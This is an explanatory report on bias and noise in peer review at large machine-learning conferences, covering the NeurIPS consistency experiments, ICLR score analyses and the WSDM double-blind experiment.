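# Bias in Peer Review at Machine-Learning Conferences and Proposals to Reduce It

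## How does a large machine-learning conference choose its papers?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs which learn from data, and its researchers publish mainly at conferences. Computer science conferences review full papers, and the conference version is usually the final one. In many other sciences, a conference talk is a preview and the journal article is the publication that counts. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers often rate computer science conferences as highly as journals, or higher. Three of the largest machine-learning conferences are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Each meets once a year and accepts roughly a quarter to a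 third of the papers it receives.

A program committee, made up mostly of volunteers, chooses the papers. A few program chairs set the rules and run the process. Under them, senior area chairs and area chairs each oversee a batch of papers, and reviewers read and score the papers. In 2026, ICML had four program chairs, 251 senior area chairs, 1,728 area chairs and 17,886 reviewers.

An acceptance has consequences outside the conference. In explaining their submission policies for 2027, the program chairs of ICLR wrote that review directs the field's attention to some findings over others and helps institutions allocate jobs, tenure, grant money and computing power. The impact of research may take years to appear, and a publication gives employers something to judge by in the meantime. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) describes hiring committees,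 funders and promotion panels that treat an ICLR acceptance as evidence of a good paper.

### Growth

NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions in 2014. It received 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025), and 30,709 in 2026, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026). ICML went from 6,538 submissions in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. ICLR grew from about 490 submissions in 2017, by the count in *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026), to 19,525 in 2026. For ICLR 2027, Arbuzov and colleagues counted 40,458 papers with public ratings on 6 November 2026. That total excludes 492 withdrawn papers and 1,682 desk rejections, in which the organisers turn a paper away without full review, usually for breaking a rule. The 40,458 papers had received 125,048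 reviews in the first round, which would amount to 188 years of full-time work if each review took three hours.

The table lists the number of submissions and the size of the committees. The ICLR figures come from the conference's fact sheet (ICLR (2026)). The ICML figures include 743 position papers, which argue for a view about the field instead of reporting new technical results.

| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Reviewers | Area chairs | Submissions per area chair |
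|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 3,704 (32%) | 18,325 | 823 | 14.1 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 (25%) | 20,518 | 1,663 | 13.0 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,357 (27%) | 21,674 | 1,634 | 11.9 |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 (27%) | 17,886 | 1,728 | 14.3 |

Conferences have kept up with submissions partly by requiring authors to review. ICLR had 8,950 reviewers in 2024, according to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), and roughly twice as many in 2025, when submissions rose 60%. That year ICLR introduced reciprocal reviewing, which requires every submission to have an author registered to review. The NeurIPS chairs wrote that recruiting on this scale makes it more likely that less experienced people will handle a paper, and in 2025 they took on more first-time area chairs, many of whom had nominated themselves. Complaints have increased too. Times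 Higher Education's *Anger at ‘arbitrary’ conference rejections after submissions soar* (2026) reports scholars' claims that the process is unfair and the organisers' reply that an influx of poorly written AI-generated work made some culling necessary.

### From submission to decision

The NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors and committee members describes each step, and ICML and ICLR follow a broadly similar process. A submitted paper may have up to nine pages of content and must not reveal who wrote it. NeurIPS uses double-blind review, in which reviewers and authors do not learn each other's names. The rule aims to keep authors' fame from affecting the scores, but it has an obvious gap because authors may also post a preprint, a public version of the paper under their own names. Reviewers must not search for the preprint, but one who finds it by accident may still review the paper.

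The authors also list their recent employers, advisers and co-authors on OpenReview, the website that hosts the whole process, and the organisers use these lists to keep the paper away from people with a conflict of interest. Reviewers then bid by marking the papers they would like to read, and software matches papers to reviewers using the bids and other information about each reviewer's expertise. A reviewer can use bidding to get hold of a friend's paper. For this reason, the NeurIPS chairs relied less on bids in 2025 and more on OpenReview's automatic matching. They thought the change probably introduced a different type of noise, but judged it worthwhile.

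Three or four reviewers now read the paper. At NeurIPS each of them gives it marks from 1 to 4 on four criteria, which NeurIPS (2026) defines in its reviewing guidelines:

- quality: whether the work is technically sound and the evidence supports the claims;
- clarity: whether an expert could follow the paper and, ideally, reproduce the results;
- significance: whether other people are likely to use the ideas or build on them;
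- originality: whether the paper offers new insight, which need not mean a new method.

The criteria depend on the type of paper. For example, a theory paper needs no experiments, while a negative result has to contradict a belief held in the field. Each reviewer also gives a confidence score from 1 to 5 and an overall score from 1 to 6, where 3 means "borderline reject" and 4 "borderline accept". A reviewer who sees a serious ethical problem can send the paper to ethics review, a separate assessment by specially recruited reviewers.

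These criteria make some disagreement unavoidable. The ICLR chairs divide the judgment of a paper into correctness and significance. They call correctness mostly objective, although checking it can take a lot of work, and significance entirely subjective and dependent on a community's taste in problems. Two careful reviewers can therefore give our student's paper different scores without either making a mistake.

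The area chair reads the reviews and writes the authors a first summary of the objections that could decide the outcome. The authors answer in a rebuttal of up to 10,000 characters per review. They can report new results but cannot upload a revised paper, although ICLR allows it. Reviewers discuss the paper with the authors and then among themselves, and they may change their scores. Nearly all the changes are increases. Among ICLR 2025 papers that reached a decision, Arbuzov and colleagues found that reviewers raised 30% of ratings and lowered 1.5%. A higher score does not always mean the reviewer was persuaded. In 2025 the NeurIPS chairs noticed that some reviewers raised a score just to end the exchange with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private discussion with the area chair.

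The area chair then recommends acceptance or rejection. No formula turns the scores into a decision. NeurIPS tells area chairs to give the comments more weight than the scores, and asks anyone who wants to overrule a unanimous set of reviewers for a justification as thorough as a full review. The area chair's own judgment decides borderline papers, whose scores are close to the acceptance cutoff. A senior area chair checks that about ten area chairs are applying the same standard in their recommendations, which is one form of calibration, and the program chairs settle the difficult cases. In 2025, some papers were accepted because an area chair argued for them against the reviewers, and some highly rated papers were rejected because an area chair found a fault that the reviewers had missed.

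Conferences differ in how much of the review record they make public. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, and those of a rejected paper only if its authors opt in. ICML released the reviews of accepted papers in 2026. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) notes that ICLR posts every reviewed submission with all its reviews. ICLR also reveals who wrote the rejected papers once the process is over. Most observational studies of bias and noise, which analyse existing records without intervening, use ICLR because few other sources let researchers compare rejected papers with accepted ones.

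Even these records are easy to misread, because many authors withdraw their papers after seeing low scores. In 2025 they withdrew a quarter of all reviewed papers, including 56% of the lowest-scoring tenth. A study of only the papers with a final decision therefore leaves out many of the lowest-scoring papers. The acceptance rate also depends on which papers are counted. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites ICLR's own count of 13,763 papers that reached a decision in 2026, out of 19,525 submissions. ICLR accepted 39% of the papers that reached a decision, or 27% of all submissions.

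### What goes into a score

A simple model helps to separate the things that can go wrong. Write the score that one reviewer gives one paper as a sum:

**score = quality + reviewer's leniency + group bias + random error**

The score should measure a paper's quality, but it also reflects leniency, group bias and random error. Leniency is a reviewer's tendency to score every paper higher or lower than a colleague would, such as giving a 5 where the colleague gives a 4. Group bias shifts the scores of all papers of some kind for a reason that should not count, such as the authors' fame. Random error is everything else, including the effects of a hurried reading or a reviewer's dislike of one method, and it differs from review to review.

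Bias favours some groups over others, whereas noise is variation that depends only on which reviewers a paper happens to get. Random error and differences in leniency both add to noise, since getting a harsh reviewer is bad luck. Leniency is worth separating from random error because a conference can, at least in principle, identify a reviewer who marks everything low and adjust the scores. In practice there is little evidence about each reviewer, since the 18,054 reviewers at ICLR 2026 wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each. Leniency can also become bias if the reviewers in one research area are harsh as a group, because their harshness then doesn't average out and every paper in that area suffers.

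Here is an example with invented numbers. Two papers have the same quality, 4.0, and the conference accepts any paper with a mean score above 4.0. Leniency varies between reviewers with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 0.6 points, and random error has a standard deviation of 0.8. Independent sources of variation add as squares, so a single review has a spread of √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.0 point. Averaging *n* independent reviews divides that spread by √*n*, which gives 0.58 points for three reviewers and 0.41 for six. Now suppose that paper B belongs to a group that reviewers mark down by 0.3 points. Each review of B carries the same −0.3, so the mean carries it too, however many reviews go into it. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chances of acceptance are these:

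| Set-up | Spread of the mean | Shift against B | Chance for A | Chance for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers | 0.58 | −0.3 | 50% | 30% |
| Six reviewers | 0.41 | −0.3 | 50% | 23% |
| Three reviewers, leniency corrected | 0.46 | −0.3 | 50% | 26% |
| Three reviewers, bias removed | 0.58 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

Doubling the number of reviewers lowers B's chance of acceptance, because B could only clear the cutoff by luck and more reviews reduce the role of luck. Better papers gain from extra reviews, but unequally. If both papers had a quality of 4.5, A's chance would rise from 81% to 89% and B's from 64% to 69%, widening the gap between them. Removing the bias gives A and B the same chance, about 50%. A conference that wants to reduce both bias and the role of luck needs a separate remedy for each.

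The model is crude. Real reviewers differ in how much of the scale they use as well as in where they centre their scores, and a prejudice may be strong in some of them and absent in others. Many studies use an even simpler model. Arbuzov and colleagues model a review as quality plus a single noise term, without terms for leniency or group bias, and define quality as whatever a paper's reviewers share. They acknowledge that a taste common to all readers therefore counts as quality, right or wrong. This type of model can estimate noise but cannot detect a bias that every reviewer holds. If every reviewer marked down an unfashionable topic by 0.3 points, the model would estimate the quality of those papers as 0.3 points lower.

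### Why a gap between groups does not prove bias

It is hard to detect bias by comparing acceptance rates, as ICLR's own figures show. About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author on the reviewing side of the conference. The organisers desk-rejected a quarter of these, and the committee accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the program committee.

Reviewers might be biased against outsiders. The papers might also be weaker, and this is how the ICLR chairs read the gap: they write that many of them clearly involve low-quality or AI-generated content, while others were excellent. Their reading is plausible, all the more because reviewers do not see the authors' names, so that a bias would have to work through a preprint or through cues in the text such as an unfamiliar style. The acceptance rates cannot settle the matter. In the model, leniency and random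 error average out over thousands of papers, and what remains is

**gap in mean scores = gap in average quality + gap in bias**

A 0.5-point gap between two groups' review scores could come from differences in paper quality, reviewer bias, or both. More data would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't show how much comes from each. Unequal acceptance rates have the same problem, and equal rates don't rule out bias. A group that expects harsh treatment may submit only its best work, and the higher quality would then hide the bias.

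No one can observe a paper's quality directly, so bias can't be measured by subtracting quality from the review score. Researchers sometimes use later citations as a stand-in for quality, but famous authors attract citations because they are famous, and acceptance itself brings a paper readers. Expert opinion is no better a measure, because it is what is being tested for bias.

Experiments can avoid this problem by holding the paper fixed. To test whether authors' names affect scores, an experimenter can show the names to some of a paper's reviewers, chosen at random, and hide them from the rest. Because the paper's quality is the same in both conditions, any systematic difference in scores comes from the names. To measure noise, a conference can send the same papers to two independent committees and compare their decisions. NeurIPS has done this twice, and each time the second committee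 rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted. A two-committee experiment does not detect shared bias, however, because two committees that mark down the same group of papers appear to agree.

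## How often would a second committee decide differently?

In the NeurIPS experiments of 2014 and 2021, two committees disagreed on only about a quarter of the papers they both reviewed, but each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. These are the only such experiments at a large machine-learning conference. Researchers have since tried to estimate the same quantities for other years from ICLR's public scores.

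### The experiments of 2014 and 2021

Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as program chairs in 2014 and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They picked 170 papers at random, about a tenth of the submissions, and split the reviewers at random into two committees. They split the area chairs by hand so that both committees covered the range of expertise. Each of the 170 papers went through the whole process twice, with separate reviews and rebuttals, and the conference accepted it if either committee did. Before the results came in, Cortes predicted that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence predicted 20%. Four papers dropped out, and the committees disagreed on 43 of the remaining 166, or 25.9%.

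By 2021 the number of submissions had grown more than fivefold, and many researchers suspected that reviewing had become noisier. That year's program chairs repeated the experiment and reported the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). They duplicated a random tenth of the submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair. In 2014 the area chairs had known which papers were duplicates, but this time the committees did not know about the experiment. When the first reviews came out, 882 of the duplicated papers were still under consideration. The committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23.0%.

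The table compares both results with the result expected if each committee accepted the same share of papers but chose them at random.

| | 2014 | 2014, by lot | 2021 | 2021, by lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 11 | 99 | 46 |
| Accepted by one committee | 43 | 64 | 203 | 310 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 90 | 580 | 527 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 38.7% | 23.0% | 35.1% |

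If two committees each accept a random share *a* of the papers, they disagree on 2*a*(1 − *a*) of them on average, because each committee has probability *a*(1 − *a*) of accepting a given paper that the other rejects. The NeurIPS committees accepted an average of 26.2% of the papers in 2014 and 22.7% in 2021, so random selection would produce the 38.7% and 35.1% disagreement in the table. The real committees agreed on about twice as many acceptances as random ones would, so selection at NeurIPS is clearly better than a lottery, but they still disagreed about two-thirds as often.

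### A quarter of the decisions, half of the accepted list

In 2021 one committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, which makes 401 acceptances. The 99 papers that both committees accepted account for 198 of them. The other 203 acceptances are the disagreements, so 203 out of 401 acceptances, or 50.6%, went to papers that the other committee turned down. In general,

**share of accepted papers that the other committee rejects = disagreement rate ÷ (2 × acceptance rate)**

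A second committee would have rejected about 51% of the accepted papers in 2021 (the 23.0% disagreement rate divided by 45.5%, the sum of the two committees' acceptance rates) and 49.4% in 2014. The disagreement rate is much lower because most papers are rejected by both committees, and each double rejection counts as an agreement. If a conference accepted 1% of papers, two committees could choose entirely different papers and still disagree on only 2% of submissions. A second committee would have accepted 14.9% of the rejected papers in 2021 and 17.5% in 2014.

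The 2014 estimate of about half is imprecise because the experiment had only 87 acceptances. Cortes and Lawrence put the share of accepted papers that a second committee would also accept between 38% and 64%. The 2021 estimate is more precise. It shows no sign that growth had made decisions noisier, but the 2014 estimate is so imprecise that the comparison could have missed a moderate change in either direction.

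The 2021 experiment also had a flaw that probably inflated disagreement slightly. The chairs asked authors to answer both sets of reviewers independently, but some authors admitted that they would write a detailed rebuttal only for the copy with better scores. For 50 papers, the authors answered on one copy alone. Only two of those papers were accepted, so these most extreme cases cannot explain many of the 203 disagreements. Withdrawals lower the disagreement rate, because the 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, and these all count as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6%. The 50.6% figure stays the same because it depends only on acceptances.

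### What the committees disagreed about

After the 2021 decisions, the program chairs showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked why the decisions had differed. The program chairs received answers about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the answers, the respondent considered the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement between the committees. In 45%, the respondent stood by the original decision, and in 7%, the respondent conceded that the other committee had been right.

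The survey comments suggest that some disagreements arose because one committee was more generous, and others because experts differed over how much a contribution was worth. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. The survey can't show how common each situation was, because both committees answered for only 18 papers, and the people who replied may have been the more diligent ones. A unanimous committee doesn't guarantee that a second would agree, since on 24 papers both committees were unanimous but reached opposite conclusions.

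Borderline papers still account for a good part of the disagreement. Area chairs had marked some acceptances and rejections as decisions they would not mind seeing changed. If a marked acceptance counts as consistent with a rejection, and a marked rejection as consistent with an ordinary acceptance, disagreement falls from 23.0% to 16.0%.

The two committees' reviews overlap less than their decisions do. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, used a language model to split the public reviews of 298 duplicated papers into separate claims and match the claims. Only 34% of reviewers' claims had a counterpart in the other committee's reviews, even when matches could differ in level of detail. The reviewers of a typical paper together raised 27 distinct issues, and 81% of all issues were each raised by only one reviewer. Ethics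 flags overlapped even less. One committee flagged 23 papers, the other flagged 22, and both flagged 3.

This fits the chairs' third group of cases. Two careful reviewers can disagree because they noticed different things, even if they would weigh any given fault the same way. A program chair could reduce missed faults by having reviewers look at more of the paper, but that wouldn't reduce differences in taste.

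### Why a more selective conference is more arbitrary

NeurIPS presents its best accepted papers as talks, called orals or spotlights depending on their prominence, and the rest as posters. The chairs used these categories and the area chairs' "could go either way" marks to work out what would have happened in 2021 at stricter and looser acceptance cutoffs.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Rejected by the other committee | By lot |
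|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| Actual list without the reluctant acceptances | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| Actual list | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Actual list plus the reluctant rejections | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

Some of the increase in disagreement at the top is automatic, since a paper picked at random is less likely to be picked twice when there are fewer places. Improvement over chance is a fairer measure. The committees did 35% better than chance, and they would have done equally well at the looser cutoff. The advantage falls to 25% at a 16% acceptance rate and to 8% for orals and spotlights. The committees chose 29 and 25 papers for talks and agreed on three. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, the first account of the results by Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, also reports that each committee rejected more than half of the other's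 spotlights outright.

A simple model of noisy scores predicts this pattern. Few papers are so good that any set of reviewers would place them in the top 3%, so most papers that reach it get there partly through lucky reviews. The figures for orals and spotlights probably exaggerate the effect, because organisers also choose these papers for their broad interest, which is another matter of taste. The 16% row does not have this problem and shows the same pattern. A conference that cuts its acceptance rate to protect its prestige should therefore expect each acceptance to depend more on luck.

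### What became of the 2014 papers

Two committees could agree with each other and still choose the wrong papers. Seven years after the first experiment, Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations for all 414 papers accepted in 2014, not only the duplicated ones. They compared the logarithm of each paper's citation count with its average review score, adjusted for lenient and harsh reviewers. The correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers and found that 427 of those 680 had appeared at other conferences or in journals. Among the rejected papers they traced, the correlation was 0.22, which is weak but clearly above zero. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

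Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. The results are compatible with that, but the contrast between accepted and rejected papers is less striking than it looks. Accepted papers have a narrow range of high scores, which weakens any correlation. The figure for rejected papers leaves out those that could not be traced. Citations also measure attention as much as quality, and nobody had asked reviewers to predict citations when they gave an overall score.

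A separate yes-or-no question about a paper's likely impact did slightly better among accepted papers, with a correlation of 0.16. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews did best, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel confident about clearly written papers and that clear papers attract more readers.

### How much of a score do reviewers share?

A two-committee experiment adds about 10% to a conference's reviewing work, so nobody runs one every year. Noise can also be estimated from ordinary reviews, by comparing the variation among one paper's scores with the variation between papers. Cortes and Lawrence did this for 2014, using the same model of a score as before but without the group-bias term. The estimated variances were 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for random error, which they interpret as the reviewer's individual opinion. Once leniency is removed,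 about half of the variation in scores reflects something that reviewers share, and half is personal.

They simulated a conference with three reviewers per paper and these proportions, and found that a second committee would accept about 63% of the accepted papers again. In the actual experiment, the figure was 50.6%. The difference is within the margin of error, but the reviewers' scores also agreed less than the model predicts. Under the fitted variances, the average scores of two three-person committees should correlate at about 0.75, because averaging reduces the effect of personal opinion. The actual correlation was 0.55. One likely reason is that the reviewers of a paper talk to each other and come to share opinions that a new committee would not share, while the model counts everything they share as quality. The two most recent studies have the same problem.

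### Huang's estimate from final scores

Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, applies this approach to nine years of ICLR, from 2017 to 2025, using 36,113 papers and 134,912 reviews. The scores are the final ones, recorded after rebuttal and discussion. The estimate has three steps:

1. Each paper has a hidden quality, and each reviewer sees that quality plus random error. Cutpoints estimated separately for each year turn the result into a score, which allows for ICLR's changes of rating scale. The fit gives the share of variation that belongs to the paper, which was between 38% and 58% depending on the year.
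2. A second model, fitted to ICLR's real decisions, predicts acceptance from a paper's average score and the spread of its scores.
3. For every paper with a decision, a simulation draws two fresh sets of reviews and applies the decision rule to both.

With the number of reviewers that ICLR used each year, the simulated committees disagreed on 20 to 25% of papers. Huang then tested the method against the 2021 experiment by adjusting that year's simulated ICLR to the NeurIPS acceptance rate. The proper comparison is with the experiment's 26.6% disagreement among papers that reached a decision. With four reviewers per paper, which Huang believes was usual at NeurIPS that year, the simulated committees disagreed on 21.9%, which is lower than sampling error would explain. With three reviewers, they disagreed on 24.0%, which is within the margin of error.

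The simulation makes committees look too consistent for at least two reasons. It treats agreement reached in discussion as if it reflected the papers' quality, and it assumes that area chairs always make the same decision when they see the same scores. With four reviewers per paper, adding randomness to the area chairs' decisions raised the simulated disagreement between committees to 25.7%. The 20 to 25% estimate is more likely too low than too high, although Huang does not call it a lower bound.

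At ICLR's actual committee sizes, simulated disagreement rose by 0.25 percentage points a year, which is indistinguishable from no change. But that series includes a shift from three to four reviewers per paper in 2021, which made decisions more consistent. With the committee fixed at two reviewers, disagreement rose by 0.62 points a year, a statistically significant trend. When Huang put withdrawn papers back into the simulation, the rise shrank to 0.21 points a year and was no longer significant. Any two committees would reject most of these low-scoring papers. As more authors withdrew, the remaining papers were harder to separate, so disagreement would have risen even if reviewers were no noisier.

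Huang therefore finds no robust trend, but with only nine yearly figures, the analysis could have missed a rise smaller than about 0.6 or 0.7 points a year.

### Arbuzov's estimate from first-round scores

Arbuzov and colleagues study the scores that reviewers give before the rebuttal, for ICLR 2023 to 2027. Their model is nearly the same as Huang's first step. A paper's quality *s* has a variance of 1 across papers, each review adds an error with variance *v*, and thresholds set for each year convert the sum into a rating. So *v* measures how much reviews of the same paper vary relative to how much papers vary in quality, and the sums for two reviews of the same paper correlate at 1/(1 + *v*). They estimate that *v* rose from 2.73 in 2023 to 4.21 in 2027, so the correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.19.

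To show how this affects decisions, they simulate a conference that accepts the 32% of papers with the highest average first-round rating, breaking ties at random, then rerun it with new reviewers. The last three columns of the table are simulated.

| ICLR | Correlation between two readings | Accepted list that a rerun returns | Accepted papers in the true top 32% | Top-tenth papers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
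| 2023 | 0.27 | 56% | 68% | 13% |
| 2024 | 0.23 | 54% | 66% | 15% |
| 2025 | 0.22 | 54% | 65% | 16% |
| 2026 | 0.20 | 52% | 64% | 17% |
| 2027 | 0.19 | 47% | 59% | 25% |

Choosing by lot would return 32% of the list. "True" refers to quality in their sense, which is whatever a paper's reviewers share.

The ratings from 2023 to 2025, when the scale stayed the same, do not support careless reviewing by an overloaded committee as the explanation. The variance among reviews of the same paper fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05. The variance between papers fell by a third, from 0.73 to 0.49, largely because reviewers gave fewer high ratings. Clear accepts, marked 8 out of 10, fell from 12.0% of ratings to 7.8%. The same amount of disagreement now affects decisions more because the papers' ratings are closer together. Arbuzov and colleagues cannot tell whether the new submissions were mostly middling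 or reviewers had become reluctant to give an 8.

The sharp drop in 2027 has different causes, mainly fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale. That year ICLR went from six rating levels to four, and by 6 November each paper had 3.1 reviews on average, down from 3.9 in 2026. The simulated share of accepted papers that belong in the top 32% fell by 5.4 percentage points. By changing one factor at a time, Arbuzov and colleagues attribute 0.7 points of the fall to more noise, 2.5 to 3.1 to fewer reviews and 1.6 to 2.2 to the coarser scale. The last two are ranges because the estimates depend on the order of the changes.

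A coarse scale does harm because it creates ties. Three reviews on a four-level scale can produce only ten different averages, and 21% of the simulated papers had exactly the average at the cutoff. The true loss may be smaller, because real area chairs would read the tied papers' reviews instead of choosing at random, and because more reviews may have arrived after the November snapshot. Restoring the 2026 number of reviews would take about 33,000 more reviews, or some 50 years of full-time work, and would recover only 2.3 points. Arbuzov and colleagues would rather redesign selection in stages.

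### Why the two studies differ

Huang finds no robust trend, while Arbuzov and colleagues find a steady decline, but only in first-round scores. Like Huang, they find no trend in final scores, and there the two models give nearly the same noise. For 2023, 2024 and 2025, Huang's estimates correspond to noise of 1.30, 1.44 and 1.34, and Arbuzov and colleagues get 1.31, 1.42 and 1.34.

The headline figures also use different units. If a rerun selects 47% of the papers on the original list, and that list contains 32% of all papers, the earlier formula implies that the two runs disagree on 34% of all papers. For 2025, the last year in both studies, the simulated disagreement is about 30% in the first-round study and 24% in Huang's.

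Huang includes withdrawn papers' scores when estimating noise but simulates decisions only for papers that received one, while Arbuzov and colleagues include withdrawn papers throughout, wherever the records allow. Leaving them out would have raised the 2025 first-round noise from 3.58 to 5.08, because removing the weakest papers narrows the differences between those that remain. If a study dropped withdrawn papers from every year, its noise estimate would rise with withdrawals.

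Final scores are a better guide than first-round scores to what a second committee would think only if discussion produces agreement that the second committee would share. The only direct evidence comes from the 2021 experiment, in which the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it, so discussion brought the committees hardly any closer. With four reviewers per paper, a correlation of 0.586 between committees implies about 0.26 between single reviewers. That is well below the 0.38 that Huang estimates from ICLR's final scores of the same year, and close to the first-round estimate of 0.27 for ICLR 2023. The comparison suggests that first-round scores are the better guide, though the conferences and years differ.

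They still don't measure ICLR's decisions, because the first-round simulation leaves out area chairs and the correction of errors through rebuttals. There is good evidence that first-round information fell from 2023 to 2027, but it would take a two-committee experiment at ICLR to find out whether final decisions there have become more arbitrary.

### Agreement after discussion

Discussion within a committee has a large effect on scores. Among papers that were not withdrawn from ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 in the first round to 0.33 at the end. Most of the increase came from reviewers raising low scores on papers that ICLR later accepted. ICLR accepted 53% of papers with a single low review when that reviewer raised the score, compared with 19% when the reviewer did not. It is unclear from the records whether the higher score led to the acceptance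 or followed a decision the committee had already reached in discussion.

Arbuzov and colleagues tested what such changes would do if reviewers learned nothing new. In a simulated ICLR 2025, each reviewer changed a score the way real reviewers had from a similar starting position, but without using any information about the paper. The correlation between reviews rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. About a third of the newly selected papers belonged there, compared with half of those they replaced. When a reviewer raises a low score merely because the others are higher, the average loses the information in that reviewer's independent opinion.

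Real rebuttals contain information. An author may show that a reviewer misread a proof, and the decision improves if the reviewer then raises the score. The simulation shows only that agreement can rise while selection gets worse, and we cannot tell from public scores how often this happens and how often rebuttals improve decisions.

Liu and colleagues had a language model check the claims in the 2021 reviews of 101 papers against the papers themselves. Agreement again did not indicate accuracy, as claims that both committees made were right no more often than claims that only one made. Area chairs nevertheless favored points that several reviewers raised. Their written decisions included 6% of the points raised by one reviewer and 57% of those raised by three or more, and they included correct points no more often than mistaken ones. The check used the published versions, in which authors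 may already have fixed the problems reviewers raised, so some of the "mistaken" criticisms were probably fair when written.

Cortes and Lawrence observe that a committee could be perfectly consistent by accepting the papers with the most references, but its decisions would still be bad. They add that a conference's errors may do less harm if they are inconsistent. Lawrence says in a 2024 talk, *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*, that "Inconsistent errors are better than consistent errors". A paper rejected through bad luck can succeed at the next conference, whereas a type of paper that every committee undervalues will keep being rejected.

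## Do reviewers favour well-known authors and institutions?

Reviewers who can see authors' names probably favour famous people and institutions. It is less clear how much favouritism remains under double-blind review, which NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR all use. The most detailed evidence comes from ICLR, where area chairs were slightly less likely to accept borderline papers from outside the leading universities than borderline papers with the same review scores from inside them.

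### The WSDM experiment

The conference on Web Search and Data Mining (WSDM) had always shown reviewers the authors' names. Its 2017 program chairs considered hiding them but ran an experiment first. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) report in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* that the chairs randomly split the reviewers into two groups of 121. One group saw names and affiliations while bidding and reviewing, and the other saw neither. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group, although a few reviews never arrived. The experiment ended before the discussion stage, when everyone learned the names, so it measured reviewers' recommendations rather than the conference's decisions.

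The analysis measures a paper's quality by the blind reviewers' ratings, then tests whether a reviewer who knew the names was more likely to recommend acceptance than that quality would predict. The result is an odds multiplier, where the odds are the chance of a positive recommendation divided by the chance of a negative one. The last column of the table shows how each multiplier would change a 25% chance of a positive recommendation.

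| Paper has | Share of papers | Odds multiplier (95% range) | 25% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| an author at a top company | 18% | 2.10 (1.31–3.35) | 41% |
| a famous author | 16% | 1.63 (1.05–2.53) | 35% |
| an author at a top university | 27% | 1.58 (1.09–2.29) | 35% |
| a female author | 44% | 0.78 (0.55–1.11) | 21% |
| mostly authors from the reviewer's country | 29% | 1.15 (0.71–1.86) | 28% |

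The top companies were Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook, and the top universities were the fifty highest ranked in computer science. An author counted as famous with at least three earlier WSDM papers and at least a hundred publications in all. Seeing the names changed which papers reviewers preferred but did not raise their scores on average. Reviewers who saw the names also bid on fewer papers (19.9 on average, against 24.9 for those who did not) and favoured papers from top universities and companies in their bids.

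The effect for women was not statistically significant, even when Tomkins and colleagues looked only at female first authors or at teams with a female majority. They then combined their result with earlier studies, most of them from other fields. All the estimates were unfavourable to women, and the combined effect was significant. But some of those studies only compared a journal before and after it began to hide authors' names, and critics of one study found that journals that had made no such change also published more women over the same period.

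### A noisy measure of quality

The WSDM analysis works only if the blind ratings measure quality well, and two blind reviewers' ratings of the same paper correlated at just 0.38. In *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019) showed that noisy ratings can lead such an analysis to find bias when no reviewer is biased. If papers from top universities really are better on average, a noisy rating captures only part of the difference, and the analysis attributes the rest to the university's name. In their simulations, a test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time could raise one 50% of the time or more, and larger samples made the problem worse. The simulated reviewers agreed with each other more than the WSDM reviewers had.

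The experiment's own figures give a rough idea of the damage. If single ratings correlate at 0.38, the average of two has a reliability of 2 × 0.38 ÷ 1.38 = 0.55. In other words, 55% of its variation reflects something the reviewers share. When two groups of papers have equal blind ratings, the other 45% of any real difference between the groups is still there:

**apparent bias = true bias + 0.45 × real gap in quality**

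Differences in paper quality could explain the whole university effect only if papers from top universities were better by about 0.7 standard deviations of the blind rating. The gap would have to be about the same for famous authors and 1.1 for companies. Those would be large gaps, but a gap of only 0.14 would make the university effect statistically insignificant, and 0.08 would do the same for the famous-author effect. The company effect is the most robust of the three and would remain significant with a gap of up to about 0.4.

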